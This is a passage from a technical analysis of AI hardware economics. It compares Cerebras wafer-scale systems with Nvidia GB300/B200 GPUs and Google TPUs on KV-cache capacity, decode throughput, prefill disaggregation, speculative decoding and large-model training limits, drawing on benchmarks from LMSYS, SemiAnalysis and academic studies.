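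Eight GB300s have 2.3 TB of memory, with about 0.8 TB left after loading K3. A 256,000-token request takes about 4 GB, including its linear-attention state, so 200 fit. In theory, eight GPUs that cost half as much as one wafer can keep as many long requests open as 59 wafers can. Operators achieve less in practice. LMSYS fitted 12.2 million tokens of cache on eight GPUs, enough for 48 such requests. About half of the shortfall comes from storing the cache at 16 bits instead of 8. Even so, the GPUs hold far more requests per dollar than the wafers do.

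Holding a request open is different from serving it quickly. At each step, the GPUs must read the weights their users need and every user's cache, so the time per step is

(weights read + number of users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth.

The first term grows with the number of users because K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, and different users need different experts. One user uses under 2% of the experts, 16 users use about a quarter, and 200 users use nearly all. The table applies the formula to requests of 256,000 tokens and leaves out all coordination delays.

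| Users per eight GPUs | Data read per step | Tokens a second, each user | Total for eight GPUs | Total for 885 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 TB | 460 | 460 | 51,000 |
| 16 | 0.52 TB | 124 | 2,000 | 220,000 |
| 64 | 1.3 TB | 50 | 3,200 | 350,000 |
| 200 | 2.2 TB | 29 | 5,700 | 640,000 |

Serving 200 users instead of one multiplies total output by more than 12 and cuts each user's speed by a factor of 16. An operator can choose any row of the table without changing hardware.

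No GPU setting in the table matches the wafers' combination of speed and total output. Serving 190 users at 1,000 tokens a second each, the wafers produce 190,000 tokens a second in total. GPUs of the same price could match that total while giving each user about 160 tokens a second, a sixth of the wafers' speed. If the wafers managed 2,000 for every user, the GPUs could match their total only at about 45 each. An operator who doesn't care about speed per user would do better with the GPUs, which at their slowest setting produce about three times as much in total as the wafers do at 1,000 tokens a second per user.

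These comparisons favour the GPUs because the table gives ceilings, and LMSYS's single-user speed was a quarter of the ceiling. They also compare the hardware by price, which favours the wafers. Even if each GPU drew 2 kilowatts with its share of the rack, 885 of them would need 1.8 megawatts, about a third less than the wafers, so the wafers would compare less well in a data centre short of power.

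Owen (2026), in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*, relays Cerebras's advice to compare systems by tokens per second per megawatt at the same output speed. This comparison is fair at speeds both systems can reach. But eight GPUs can't reach 1,000 tokens a second on K3 by reading weights faster, so there may be no GPU result to compare with at the wafers' normal speed.

### Longer requests and more users

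The figure of 190 requests depends heavily on the average request length. Each row below assumes 8-bit caches and, for the GPUs, perfect use of memory.

| Tokens per request | Cache on each full-attention wafer | Requests on 59 wafers | Requests on eight GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 37 MB | 760 | 610 |
| 96,300 | 55 MB | 505 | 450 |
| 256,000 | 147 MB | 190 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 576 MB | 48 | 56 |

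The first two lengths come from a disagreement. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras designed its service for an average of 64,000 tokens. They collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex and found a median of 96,300 tokens, with almost half above 128,000. They suspect Cerebras's figure is lower because its public service capped requests at 128,000 tokens, which excluded customers with longer ones. Their own sample is skewed toward long requests, because coding agents read far more text than people who chat. But memory use is proportional to length, so the mean matters more than the median, and a minority of very long requests raises the mean. Chieng's assumption of 256,000 tokens is therefore cautious for agents and pessimistic for chat.

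In the last row, 48 requests are too few to occupy 59 wafers, so some would sit idle. Xie and colleagues expect Cerebras's customers to avoid this by offering shorter context limits than a model supports, for instance 256,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the full million.

Capacity for more users is cheap to add at first, but then has to be bought in large steps. An operator with fewer users could put a linear layer beside each full-attention layer and fit K3 on 47 wafers. That would leave only 12 GB per wafer for the cache, enough for about 80 long requests. Adding twelve wafers, for a total of 59, would raise the limit to 190, but the simplest way to go beyond that is to add a second set of 59. Xie and colleagues find a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which needs about 20 wafers before it can serve anyone and about 40 to serve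 256 requests at once. In either case, a small customer pays for nearly the whole machine, so wafers are a poor fit for anyone without steady, heavy traffic.

All of these numbers depend on K3's compressed cache. SGLang calculates that ordinary attention with the same number of heads would store 48 KB per token in each layer at 16 bits, over 40 times as much. At 8 bits, a single 256,000-token request would then take more than 6 GB on each full-attention wafer, and only four such requests would fit. K3 also limits full attention to 24 of its 93 layers. Model designers made both choices to save memory on GPUs, but wafers benefit more because they have so little memory. Xie and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about large models on wafers, concede that this kind of compression could make Cerebras attractive even for models above a trillion parameters. But a developer whose next model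 uses a larger cache could lose most of its capacity on wafers.

### Why prefill goes to other chips

Prefill gains nothing from SRAM's bandwidth because it is limited by arithmetic. At 16 bits, a WSE-3 Turbo does as much arithmetic as 11 to 14 B200s and costs about as much as 15 GPUs, so the two offer nearly the same arithmetic per dollar. But K3's experts use 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, which favours GPUs. For Kimi K2.6, Cerebras stores weights at 4 bits but computes at 16, which saves space on the wafer but not time.

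The larger drawback is that prefill takes up wafers that could be generating answers. Reading a new prompt of 256,000 tokens requires about 53 quadrillion operations for the weights alone, which would take all 59 wafers 29 milliseconds at their peak rate. In that time, they could generate about 5,500 tokens at 190,000 tokens a second. If the answer is 1,000 tokens long, decode takes 5 milliseconds, and prefill accounts for 85% of the machine's time. Moving prefill to other hardware would let the same wafers serve more than six times as many requests.

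The gain depends on how much of each prompt is new. An agent working in many steps sends nearly the same text each time, so the service can reuse the stored cache for the part it has already seen. If only a tenth of the prompt is new, prefill's share of the wafers' time drops to about 35% and the gain to a factor of 1.5. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt on one smaller model, which implies that prefill had been using at least 80% of the wafers' time there.

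Splitting the work between a GPU rack and wafers means moving the cache from one to the other. For a 256,000-token request on K3, the cache is about 4 GB, including the linear-attention states. Transferring it over a 100 GB/s connection takes 40 milliseconds, while the prefill would take a GB300 rack at least a third of a second at the B200's 16-bit rate. The wafers can receive their separate shares in half a millisecond, so their slow outside links are adequate. Without compression, the cache in the full-attention layers would be over 40 times as large, and the transfer would take longer than the prefill.

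The first joint design from Nvidia and Cerebras follows this division. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) describes GB300 racks that process the prompt and send the cache over Ethernet to CS-3 systems, which generate the answer. The companies have not published speed or efficiency results for this combination. GeekRadar points out that a congested link or a busy set of wafers could cancel out the time saved.

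Disaggregated inference therefore makes the wafers more productive by adding chips with HBM back to the system. These chips don't have to come from Nvidia. Talpade's deployment used AMD's GPUs, and Amazon's Trainium can do the same work. But the buyer of a wafer system still has to wait for HBM and advanced packaging, and the more input a service processes relative to its output, the more of its hardware budget it spends on chips that need them.

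Using different chips for prefill and decode also introduces a risk that a fleet of identical GPUs doesn't have. Xie and colleagues note that a buyer fixes the ratio of prefill chips to decode chips when ordering machines that should last five years or more. Reasoning models raised demand for decode, and agents' reuse of caches then lowered demand for prefill. An operator with only GPUs could reassign them each time, while one with wafers would have one group of machines idle, waiting for the other.

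Cerebras also says the CS-4 supports a finer split, in which another chip holds the KV cache and computes attention while the wafer handles the rest of each layer. That would lift the limit of 190 requests but slow generation. For one 256,000-token request, reading a layer's cache from a single GPU's HBM takes 18 microseconds, and the round trip takes another 4. Over 24 layers, this adds more than half a millisecond per token, which would cut a user's 2,000 tokens a second to about half unless several GPUs shared the reading.

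### Speculative decoding

The calculation so far assumes that each pass through the model produces one token. With speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. It keeps the tokens up to the first mistake, so the output is the same as without the draft. For a single user on GPUs, checking the extra tokens adds almost no time, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. With this method, LMSYS raised K3's speed on GB300s from 112.5 to about 423 tokens a second. Xie and colleagues had put the theoretical limit for GPUs of this generation at 200 tokens a second per user on frontier models, so their forecast of a 20- to 40-fold advantage for the CS-4 is too high for the single-user case.

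The benefit shrinks as the GPUs get busier. On chat, LMSYS found that K3 accepted about 2.7 tokens per pass and rejected five of the eight positions it checked. With 256 requests in a batch, checking tokens that get rejected uses computing capacity that other users' requests need. LMSYS trained the system to drop drafted tokens that were unlikely to be accepted, which raised total output on chat by 68% compared with checking every drafted token.

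On wafers, the benefit of speculative decoding depends on the length of the request. With a short prompt, checking eight positions raises the arithmetic time from about 7 microseconds to 55 but leaves the 118 microseconds of hops unchanged. If the model accepts 2.7 tokens per pass, the minimum time per token falls by half. With 256,000 tokens in the cache, the time for attention multiplies too, and a pass takes about 500 microseconds instead of 165. At 2.7 tokens per pass, that is 185 microseconds per token, slightly slower than without speculation. A shorter draft would help, but the wafer has much less idle arithmetic capacity for checking guesses than a GPU does.

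## What calculation and simulation predict for training large models

Training suits a wafer less well than decode does. Each training step processes a batch of millions of tokens together, so a chip uses every weight it fetches thousands of times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the example of Falcon-180B, whose training they estimate had each GPU multiply a 12,288-by-6,144 block of weights by 2,048 tokens at a time. At 16 bits, that is about 1,365 operations per byte, five times what a B200 needs to reach its peak rate. Speed therefore depends on arithmetic, and a wafer does the arithmetic of about seven B200s at the price of 15 GPUs. (Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training text, is a partial exception.)

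### What training has to store

Inference needs only the weights, often at 4 bits each. Training also needs a gradient for every parameter, meaning the correction that the latest batch suggests, and the records of the optimiser, the algorithm that applies the corrections. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two running averages per parameter. Hall, Schreiber and Lie, in *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, a white paper from 2021, count 4 bytes for each of these four numbers. A model with a trillion parameters then needs

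4 TB (weights) + 4 TB (gradients) + 8 TB (running averages) = 16 TB.

This would fill 89 B200s or 364 wafers. Training a mixture-of-experts model takes the same 16 bytes for every parameter, including those inactive for a given token. Kimi K3 takes 1.6 TB to serve but would take about 45 TB to train.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass uses them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hall and colleagues estimate that activations take 7.5 TB for a batch of 3.2 million tokens, compared with 2.8 TB for everything else.

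### How GPU clusters divide the work

One hypothetical model has a trillion parameters, all of them active, in 100 layers, each about 35,000 numbers wide. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumptions, its batch would be about 11.4 million tokens. About 13,500 B200 GPUs running at half their peak 16-bit rate would finish the training in three months.

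Developers can divide such a job in four ways. The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to a split among eight groups of chips, with 2 bytes per number.

| Method | What each group holds | What the groups exchange | Total traffic per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | An eighth of the layers | Activations, where one group's layers end | 11 TB |
| Data parallelism | The whole model and an eighth of the batch | Gradients, once per step | 28 TB |
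| Expert parallelism | An eighth of each layer's experts | Activations, at nearly every layer | 140 TB |
| Tensor parallelism | An eighth of every weight matrix | Partial results, at every layer | 2,260 TB |

The expert row assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same depth and width.

Pipeline parallelism is the cheapest in traffic, but later groups have to wait for earlier ones. If a developer cuts the batch into m pieces and sends them through p groups one after another, each group is idle for a fraction

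(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

of the time. With eight groups and eight pieces, that is 47%; with 64 pieces, it is 10%. Newer schedules can remove the idle time altogether, but they need at least 2p − 1 pieces. Data parallelism also uses up the batch, since every copy of the model needs its own tokens. Tensor parallelism needs no extra tokens, which is why developers use it despite the traffic. They usually confine it to GPUs that share the fastest links. Large runs combine several methods, because each becomes inefficient when pushed too far alone.

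### Streaming the weights through a wafer

Cerebras proposed to avoid most of this complexity by using data parallelism alone. In its weight-streaming design, an external memory system called MemoryX holds the weights and optimiser state, and sends the weights to every wafer one layer at a time. Each wafer applies them to its own share of the batch, keeps the activations and discards the weights. In the backward pass, MemoryX sends the weights again in reverse order, and the wafers return gradients. A network called SwarmX adds up the gradients on their way to MemoryX, which updates the weights. This is the reverse of the arrangement used for inference.

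The wafer's 150 GB/s link is too slow for streaming weights during decode, but training is more forgiving because each weight does far more work per trip. In the forward pass, the wafer receives 2 bytes per parameter and does two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, it sends out a 4-byte gradient and does four operations per token. Either way, arithmetic takes as long as communication when

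tokens per wafer = arithmetic rate ÷ link bandwidth.

For the WSE-3, this is 15.6 PFLOP/s ÷ 150 GB/s, or about 104,000 tokens. The CS-4 doubles both numbers, so the ratio stays roughly the same. In 2021, the WSE-2 needed only about 39,000 tokens, based on the raw rate of 5.8 PFLOP/s given in Cerebras' *Scaling Up and Out*. Hall and colleagues expected each wafer to have hundreds of thousands of tokens.

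The wafer cannot hold that many tokens, though. Hall and colleagues keep every layer's activations in its SRAM until the backward pass. By their figures, GPT-3 takes 2.3 MB per token, so the WSE-2's 40 GB would hold about 17,000 tokens, less than half the number needed. A WSE-3 would hold about 6,200 of the 104,000 tokens needed for the trillion-parameter model. The wafer could discard some activations and recompute them later, which takes more arithmetic, or move them to external memory. The link has capacity to move them, since little data leaves the wafer during the forward pass.

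Batch size is a harder limit. An 11.4-million-token batch can keep about 110 wafers fully busy. Adding more would not shorten the run, because each wafer must receive the whole model at every step. For a trillion parameters, sending the model takes 13 seconds in the forward pass, and returning the gradients takes another 27. A run of 1.75 million steps at 40 seconds each takes 2.2 years. The CS-4's faster link would halve that time, and a larger batch or lower-precision numbers would reduce it further, but a GPU cluster can finish in three months without any of these changes.

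Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. With K3's proportions, MemoryX would send 27 parameters for each one that a given token uses, so each wafer would need 2.8 million tokens to stay busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch size such models can use grows in proportion to the square root of their sparsity, but this would make up for only about a fifth of the loss.

Splitting each layer between two wafers saves little time. In the forward pass, one wafer takes 0.13 seconds to process a layer for 104,000 tokens. With two, each wafer needs half as long for its weights but another 0.05 seconds to exchange activations over the same link, so they finish at most 15% sooner.

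Keeping the weights on the wafers, as in inference, would reduce traffic on the link. At 2 bytes per weight and 4 per gradient, the weights and gradients would occupy at least 137 wafers, and each wafer could send its own gradients in 0.2 seconds. Hall and colleagues say Cerebras has trained moderate-sized networks in such a pipeline. They reject it for giant networks because the first of p groups must store activations for 2p − 1 pieces of the batch. With 137 groups, that is 273 pieces, and the weights and gradients would already have filled the SRAM.

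Weight streaming is more attractive for jobs that need a lot of memory but little arithmetic, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small dataset). In December 2024, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories showed that a single CS-3 with external memory could run training steps on a trillion-parameter model without code to divide the model among chips. They then scaled up to 16 systems. But at the full dense rate, the 20-trillion-token run would take about 240 years on one CS-3 and about 15 years on 16.

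### Limits on data movement and latency

GPU clusters also run into limits of this kind, only much later. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model of the largest run that a cluster could complete in three months. Two parts of training have to happen in order: each layer needs the previous layer's output, and each step needs the weights from the previous step. More chips cannot speed up either sequence. A larger batch would mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. A common approximation for the improvement from one step is

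improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and a larger batch averages out the noise. When the batch size reaches the noise scale, also called the critical batch size, each training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch from there raises this only to two thirds.

The absolute limit comes from latency, the delay before a multiplication or message finishes, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications in each direction, so a step through L layers takes at least 4L times the latency. They assume 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes the number of steps 20N ÷ b for N parameters and a batch of b tokens. Together these give

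minimum training time = 80 × N × L × latency ÷ b.

With 100 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 440 trillion parameters. Training a model with N parameters takes 120N² operations, or about 2 × 10³¹ for this one. The estimate can keep the batch size fixed because only the ratio of batch size to depth matters, and the two are expected to grow at similar rates.

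Bandwidth becomes a problem earlier. To finish a larger run in the same three months, a developer needs more chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Halving all three dimensions of a piece cuts its arithmetic to an eighth but the data to be exchanged only to a quarter. Eventually chips spend longer exchanging data than computing. In the simulations, when a run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, some 170 times the trillion-parameter run above, H100s in servers of eight fall below 80% of the speed a single GPU can sustain. In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the largest runs, growing 4.2-fold a year, would reach 10²⁸ operations in about three years.

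They then tested which hardware changes would postpone this slowdown.

| Hardware | Run size at which efficiency falls |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with ordinary networking | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenfold cut in latency | 9 × 10³¹ |

The rows are for dense models, which don't use mixture-of-experts. Batch size matters more than any of these changes. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows with the cube root, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported, ordinary H100 servers stay efficient up to 3 × 10³³ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the cube-root assumption optimistic, and they stress that their estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. The model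 also ignores chip failures, which would lower the limits. Money may run out before training reaches these limits, because a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

A larger processor would help if its external bandwidth grew along with its computing speed. In part of their analysis, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat an eight-GPU server as one processor and calculate the smallest square block of weights it must hold so that splitting a layer across servers doesn't slow it down. An H100 server on an ordinary network needs a block 26,400 weights wide. With 4.5 times the bandwidth between servers, 5,900 is enough, and latency replaces bandwidth as the limit. By the same formula, the WSE-3 would need a block about 139,000 wide, about four times the width of a layer in the trillion-parameter model. The wafer has roughly twice the server's 16-bit computing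 speed but less than half its external bandwidth, so by this measure it would reach the bandwidth limit sooner.

A signal crosses the wafer in 0.7 microseconds, but this latency advantage applies only while a layer fits on one wafer. In a 440-trillion-parameter model, each layer's weights would fill 200 wafers, and the partial results would have to travel over links that take at least 2 microseconds per hop. Cerebras's current design therefore would not raise the ceiling by much.

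### Simulations of wafers with DRAM

The most favourable recent result for wafer-scale training comes from a simulation of a different machine. *WATOS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a wafer carrying 56 compute dies, each with 70 GB of DRAM beside it. The whole wafer has 3.9 TB of memory and can perform 39.6 PFLOP/s, and neighbouring dies exchange data at terabytes a second. The paper's software searches for the best way to divide a model across the dies. Across several models, the simulated wafer trained 1.92 times as fast as eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs running Megatron, Nvidia's standard training software.

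The comparison is hard to apply to real hardware. Wang and colleagues raised the GPUs' memory from 2.3 to 3.9 TB to match the wafer. They also set memory bandwidth at 2 TB/s for both, which handicaps the GPUs because they list 8 TB/s for the real GPU system. However, they favour the GPUs by assuming each delivers 5 PFLOP/s, more than twice the B200's dense 16-bit rate. The comparison gives both systems the same arithmetic throughput and does not show which would train more per dollar or per watt.

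Much of the gain came from scheduling. The simulated wafer was slower than the GPUs when it used Megatron's way of dividing the work. Megatron's method relies on any chip being able to reach any other directly, but on a wafer data has to pass from die to die. Wang and colleagues' software splits each layer among four dies where Megatron would use eight. It also moves some activations from the crowded early stages of the pipeline to dies with spare memory, and recomputes others. On the same simulated wafer, it outperformed Cerebras-style weight streaming by a factor of 1.53.

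These results don't apply directly to the WSE-3, which has about a ninetieth of the simulated wafer's memory. The simulated design joins separately made, pre-tested dies with advanced packaging such as CoWoS and needs large amounts of DRAM, so if built, it would compete with GPUs for the same scarce supplies. The tests were also far below frontier scale. The largest model had 671 billion parameters, and the largest test compared four wafers with 32 GPUs. In that test, the wafers kept their lead even with only 400 GB/s between them, partly because a model that needs three GPU servers fits on two wafers.

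Other simulated designs use light to get around slow outside links. *ChipLight* (2026) models clusters of small dies joined by optical connections. Its H100 baseline at first speeds up in proportion to its size, then hits a "communication wall", as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's theory predicts. The optical designs keep a clear lead at large scale. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) puts 16 GPU-sized dies on a wafer and gives each an 800 GB/s port to the outside, for a total of 12.8 TB/s, about 85 times the WSE-3's external bandwidth. Optical parts need retuning as the chips beneath them heat up and cool down, and the study examines the link stalls this can cause.

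## What benchmarks have measured

Measured speeds are well below the calculated ceilings. On May 6, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, at 981 output tokens a second on Cerebras's service. According to Cerebras (2026), this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median provider. Those ratios imply about 146 tokens a second for the GPU provider and about 43 for the median. A calculation that counts only arithmetic and hops between wafers, like the one for Kimi K3, gives a ceiling of more than 9,000 tokens a second for K2.6 on 20 CS-3 systems. The measured speed was about a tenth of that, even with speculative decoding.

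Artificial Analysis also timed a complete request with a 10,000-token prompt, some reasoning and a 500-token answer. Cerebras finished it in 5.6 seconds and Moonshot's own service in 163.7 seconds. At 981 tokens a second, the answer takes about half a second, so Cerebras spent most of the 5.6 seconds on the prompt and the reasoning.

The test conditions probably favoured Cerebras. Artificial Analysis used a private endpoint, and Cerebras offered K2.6 only to selected business customers. James Wang, the company's director of product marketing, told VentureBeat (2026) that on a public service a single user could take over the whole cluster. Many GPU providers choose low cost over speed, so the 6.7-fold gap reflects business decisions as well as hardware. Cerebras did not say how many users its machines could serve at 981 tokens a second, so outsiders cannot work out the cost per token. Wang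 said only that the company's prices were usually in the middle to upper part of the range charged by GPU providers.

GPUs can also run much faster than the services in that comparison. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user on GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, from a single B200 server. The server ran TileRT, software that combines the whole decode step into one continuous GPU program, and was about three times as fast as GB300s with the usual software. LMSYS's 423 tokens a second on the larger Kimi K3 is similar. The wafers' lead over the best GPU demonstrations is therefore closer to twofold than sevenfold, although the models differ and the GPUs reached these speeds with few users.

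For larger models, the reported speeds of wafer-scale processors come from companies that sell the service. OpenAI, for example, advertises a maximum of 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Academic tests on real wafers

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research wrote their own software for Cerebras's wafers and published their methods. The first of their two studies, *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compared a WSE-2 with Nvidia's A100 because TSMC made both chips with its 7-nanometre process. On Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens, the wafer generated 2,480 tokens a second, while one A100 generated 78.

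A single A100 is a weak baseline because several GPUs can share the work of reading the weights. The conference version, *WaferLLM* (2025), compares the wafer with clusters of A100s and reports a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. The University of Edinburgh says the baseline was 16 GPUs and that the wafer was up to twice as energy-efficient.

In tests of individual operations, the wafer's advantage was greater in decode than in prefill. Decode mostly multiplies a matrix by a vector, and on this operation the wafer was up to 606 times as fast as an A100 and 16 times as energy-efficient. On the matrix-matrix multiplication used in prefill, it was seven to eight times as fast, but in the early version of the paper it did only about 30% as much work per joule.

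A complete model gained much less than the matrix-vector result would suggest. He and colleagues attribute this to the small memory of each core, which forced them to split the model into stages that often waited for one another, cutting the use of the chip fivefold. Adding cores also slowed Llama 3 8B's decoding for a single user, from 2,700 tokens a second on a block of 420 by 420 cores, about a fifth of the wafer, to 2,243 on a block of 660 by 660, because messages had farther to travel. The two largest models, with 34 and 72 billion parameters, did not fit on the wafer, so the researchers ran some of the layers and scaled up the result, which leaves out any delay between wafers.

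The second study, *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used the newer CS-3 and added two features that commercial services rely on. One lets a new request take the place of a finished one immediately. Without it, short requests in a batch wait for the longest to finish, which wasted 45 to 68% of the computation with eight requests per batch. The other lets the cores direct tokens to the right experts without using an outside computer. On the same hardware, the new software produced 6 to 56 times as much total output as WaferLLM, and in matched tests it added less than 10% to the time per token. Wafer benchmark results can therefore depend as much on the software as on the chip.

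The GPU baseline was Nvidia's H200 running SGLang. The table gives decode results for 4,000 tokens of context, with both systems configured for speed. The last column compares the wafers with a group of GPUs that draws about the same power.

| Model | Wafers | Tokens a second per user, wafers | Tokens a second per user, GPUs | Wafers' total output relative to GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2,163 | 355 | 13.0 times |
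| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 2,770 | 393 | 8.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 1,085 | 243 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1,647 | 276 | 10.6 times |

When both systems served more requests at once, the wafers were still 3.7 to 8.4 times as fast for each user. Their lead in total output shrank to 1.2 to 2.3 times on three models and disappeared on Qwen3.5-35B. At this setting, the GPUs processed 9 to 22 times as many tokens as the wafers in prefill.

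These figures are partly projections. The researchers timed the parts of each model on real wafers and added up the times. For the two largest models, they had two wafers and projected the results to six and eight. Hand-offs between wafers added less than 1% to the time per token, but that is weak evidence about a model spread over 59 wafers. For the GPUs, they measured one copy of each model and assumed that output would grow in exact proportion to the number of GPUs, which favours the GPUs. The energy figures come from the manufacturers' power ratings, not from meter readings.

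The result also depends on what the comparison holds equal. The study matches power, which means 20 H200s per wafer, whereas an earlier version matched chip area. A wafer has about as much silicon as 54 dies of the largest ordinary size, and the H200's die is close to that size. Matching by area would therefore multiply the GPUs' total output by about 2.7 and erase the wafers' lead at the high-output setting.

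Two other features of the test affect the comparison in opposite ways. The H200 is a generation older than the B200 and GB300, which favors the wafers. The improvement was large: Xie and colleagues cite tests in which GB300s had 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and 100 times at 120. But the research software wastes much of the wafers' memory. GPT-OSS-120B's weights take about 60 GB, but the software spreads them over eight wafers with a total of 352 GB, partly because every core keeps a full copy of its program. K2.6's weights fill more than half the memory of Cerebras's 20 machines, so the company's own software probably uses each wafer's memory more efficiently.

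### GPUs and TPUs on shared benchmarks

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a benchmark that repeatedly tests chips under different loads and records total throughput and speed per user. Its AgentX test replays real sessions of coding agents. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, the context in these sessions grows with each turn, and the server can read most of it from its cache.

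SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares chips on this test at 50 tokens a second per user, with results up to August 21, 2026. Nvidia's GB300 racks processed 8,047 tokens a second per GPU, at an estimated $0.08 per million tokens. Nvidia's B200 processed 3,976 at $0.12, and AMD's MI355X processed 1,622 at $0.26. By these estimates, AMD's chip cost about three times as much per token as the GB300.

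These totals include prompt tokens, many of them already in the cache, so they are far higher than the number of tokens the model writes. The same is true of LMSYS's result of 2,633 tokens a second per GPU for K3 on GB300s, which used separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode. In another LMSYS test, eight GB300s served 48 coding-agent sessions, many with contexts around 100,000 tokens, and generated 541 tokens a second in total, or about 11 per session. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the total would have been roughly 3,000. Part of the shortfall came from the same GPUs also having to read new prompt text, but a gap this wide shows that the theoretical ceilings for GPUs are very optimistic.

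GPUs struggle most when they must handle long contexts at high speed. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* sets a target of 200 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, B300s reached it at $1.41 per million tokens and GB300s at $2.10. On the agentic test, the B300, GB300, B200 and MI355X could not reach it at any price.

Independent results for Google's current TPU, Ironwood, first appeared in September 2026. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports tests of the chip running Qwen3.5-397B with 8-bit numbers, 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

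| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens a second per chip, at 20 per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Average wait for the first token, 256 requests at once | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |

At most speeds, the TPU processed fewer tokens per chip than the GPUs but cost less per token. Its cost advantage was largest at the slowest setting in the table, where it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. These figures use SemiAnalysis's cost estimates for a large customer that buys the chips. With Google's own costs, the advantages rise to 77% and 130%.

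The comparison leaves out two of Nvidia's strengths. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so Ibarra and colleagues give Nvidia the lead for services that can accept the small loss of quality from 4-bit numbers. GB300 racks that separate prefill from decode were about 30% better per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. Google's public software could not yet separate the two stages efficiently, although the company has done so internally for years. Google had also spent hundreds of engineering hours on this one model, so the results may not apply to other models.

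Evidence on Amazon's Trainium is thinner. When SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark in October 2025, it promised TPU and Trainium results within two months. The TPU results took eleven months and did not include Trainium.

The older industry benchmark, MLPerf, has a similar gap. Companies run its tests themselves under common rules and submit the results. A record 24 organisations took part in the April 2026 round, according to Kanter (2026) in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*. But Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that the accelerators came only from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Google had last submitted a TPU a year earlier, and The Decoder notes that Cerebras was also absent.

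MLPerf therefore provides detailed results for GPUs but no way to compare them with current TPUs or wafer-scale processors. Its largest entry, described by StorageReview, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 288 Nvidia GPUs. They generated 2.49 million tokens a second, or about 8,700 per GPU, when they could process requests in any order. With limits on response time, the total fell to 1.56 million.

### Adding GPUs for prefill

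Cerebras has tested disaggregated inference on its own commercial service. On November 14, 2026, it moved prefill for GPT-OSS-120B from its CS-3 systems to AMD GPUs while customers were using the model. Talpade, writing for the company, reports five times the throughput per megawatt with no loss of generation speed.

The baseline was CS-3 systems alone, so the result doesn't show that wafers with GPUs produce more than GPUs alone. The published data cover only about four hours and give throughput relative to the starting level, not in tokens. Throughput on a live service also depends on how many requests arrive, and Talpade gives no figures for traffic, prompt length or the number of GPUs.

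The MeshRT study tested the same model, which allows a rough guess at the missing comparison. A fivefold gain requires wafers to spend 80% of their time on prefill. By the study's high-output figures, they would do so if customers sent about 8,500 new prompt tokens for every 1,000 tokens generated. With that mix, eight wafers alone could complete about 32 requests a second, and 160 H200s drawing similar power could complete about 119. A fivefold gain would raise the wafers' output from about a quarter of the GPUs' output to about a third above it, while each user's answer arrived about five times as fast.

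This estimate combines results from two different software systems, so the one-third lead could easily be wrong. Newer GPUs would also be harder to match than the H200. Still, the estimate suggests that disaggregation can nearly eliminate a large deficit in total output.

### What a fair comparison requires

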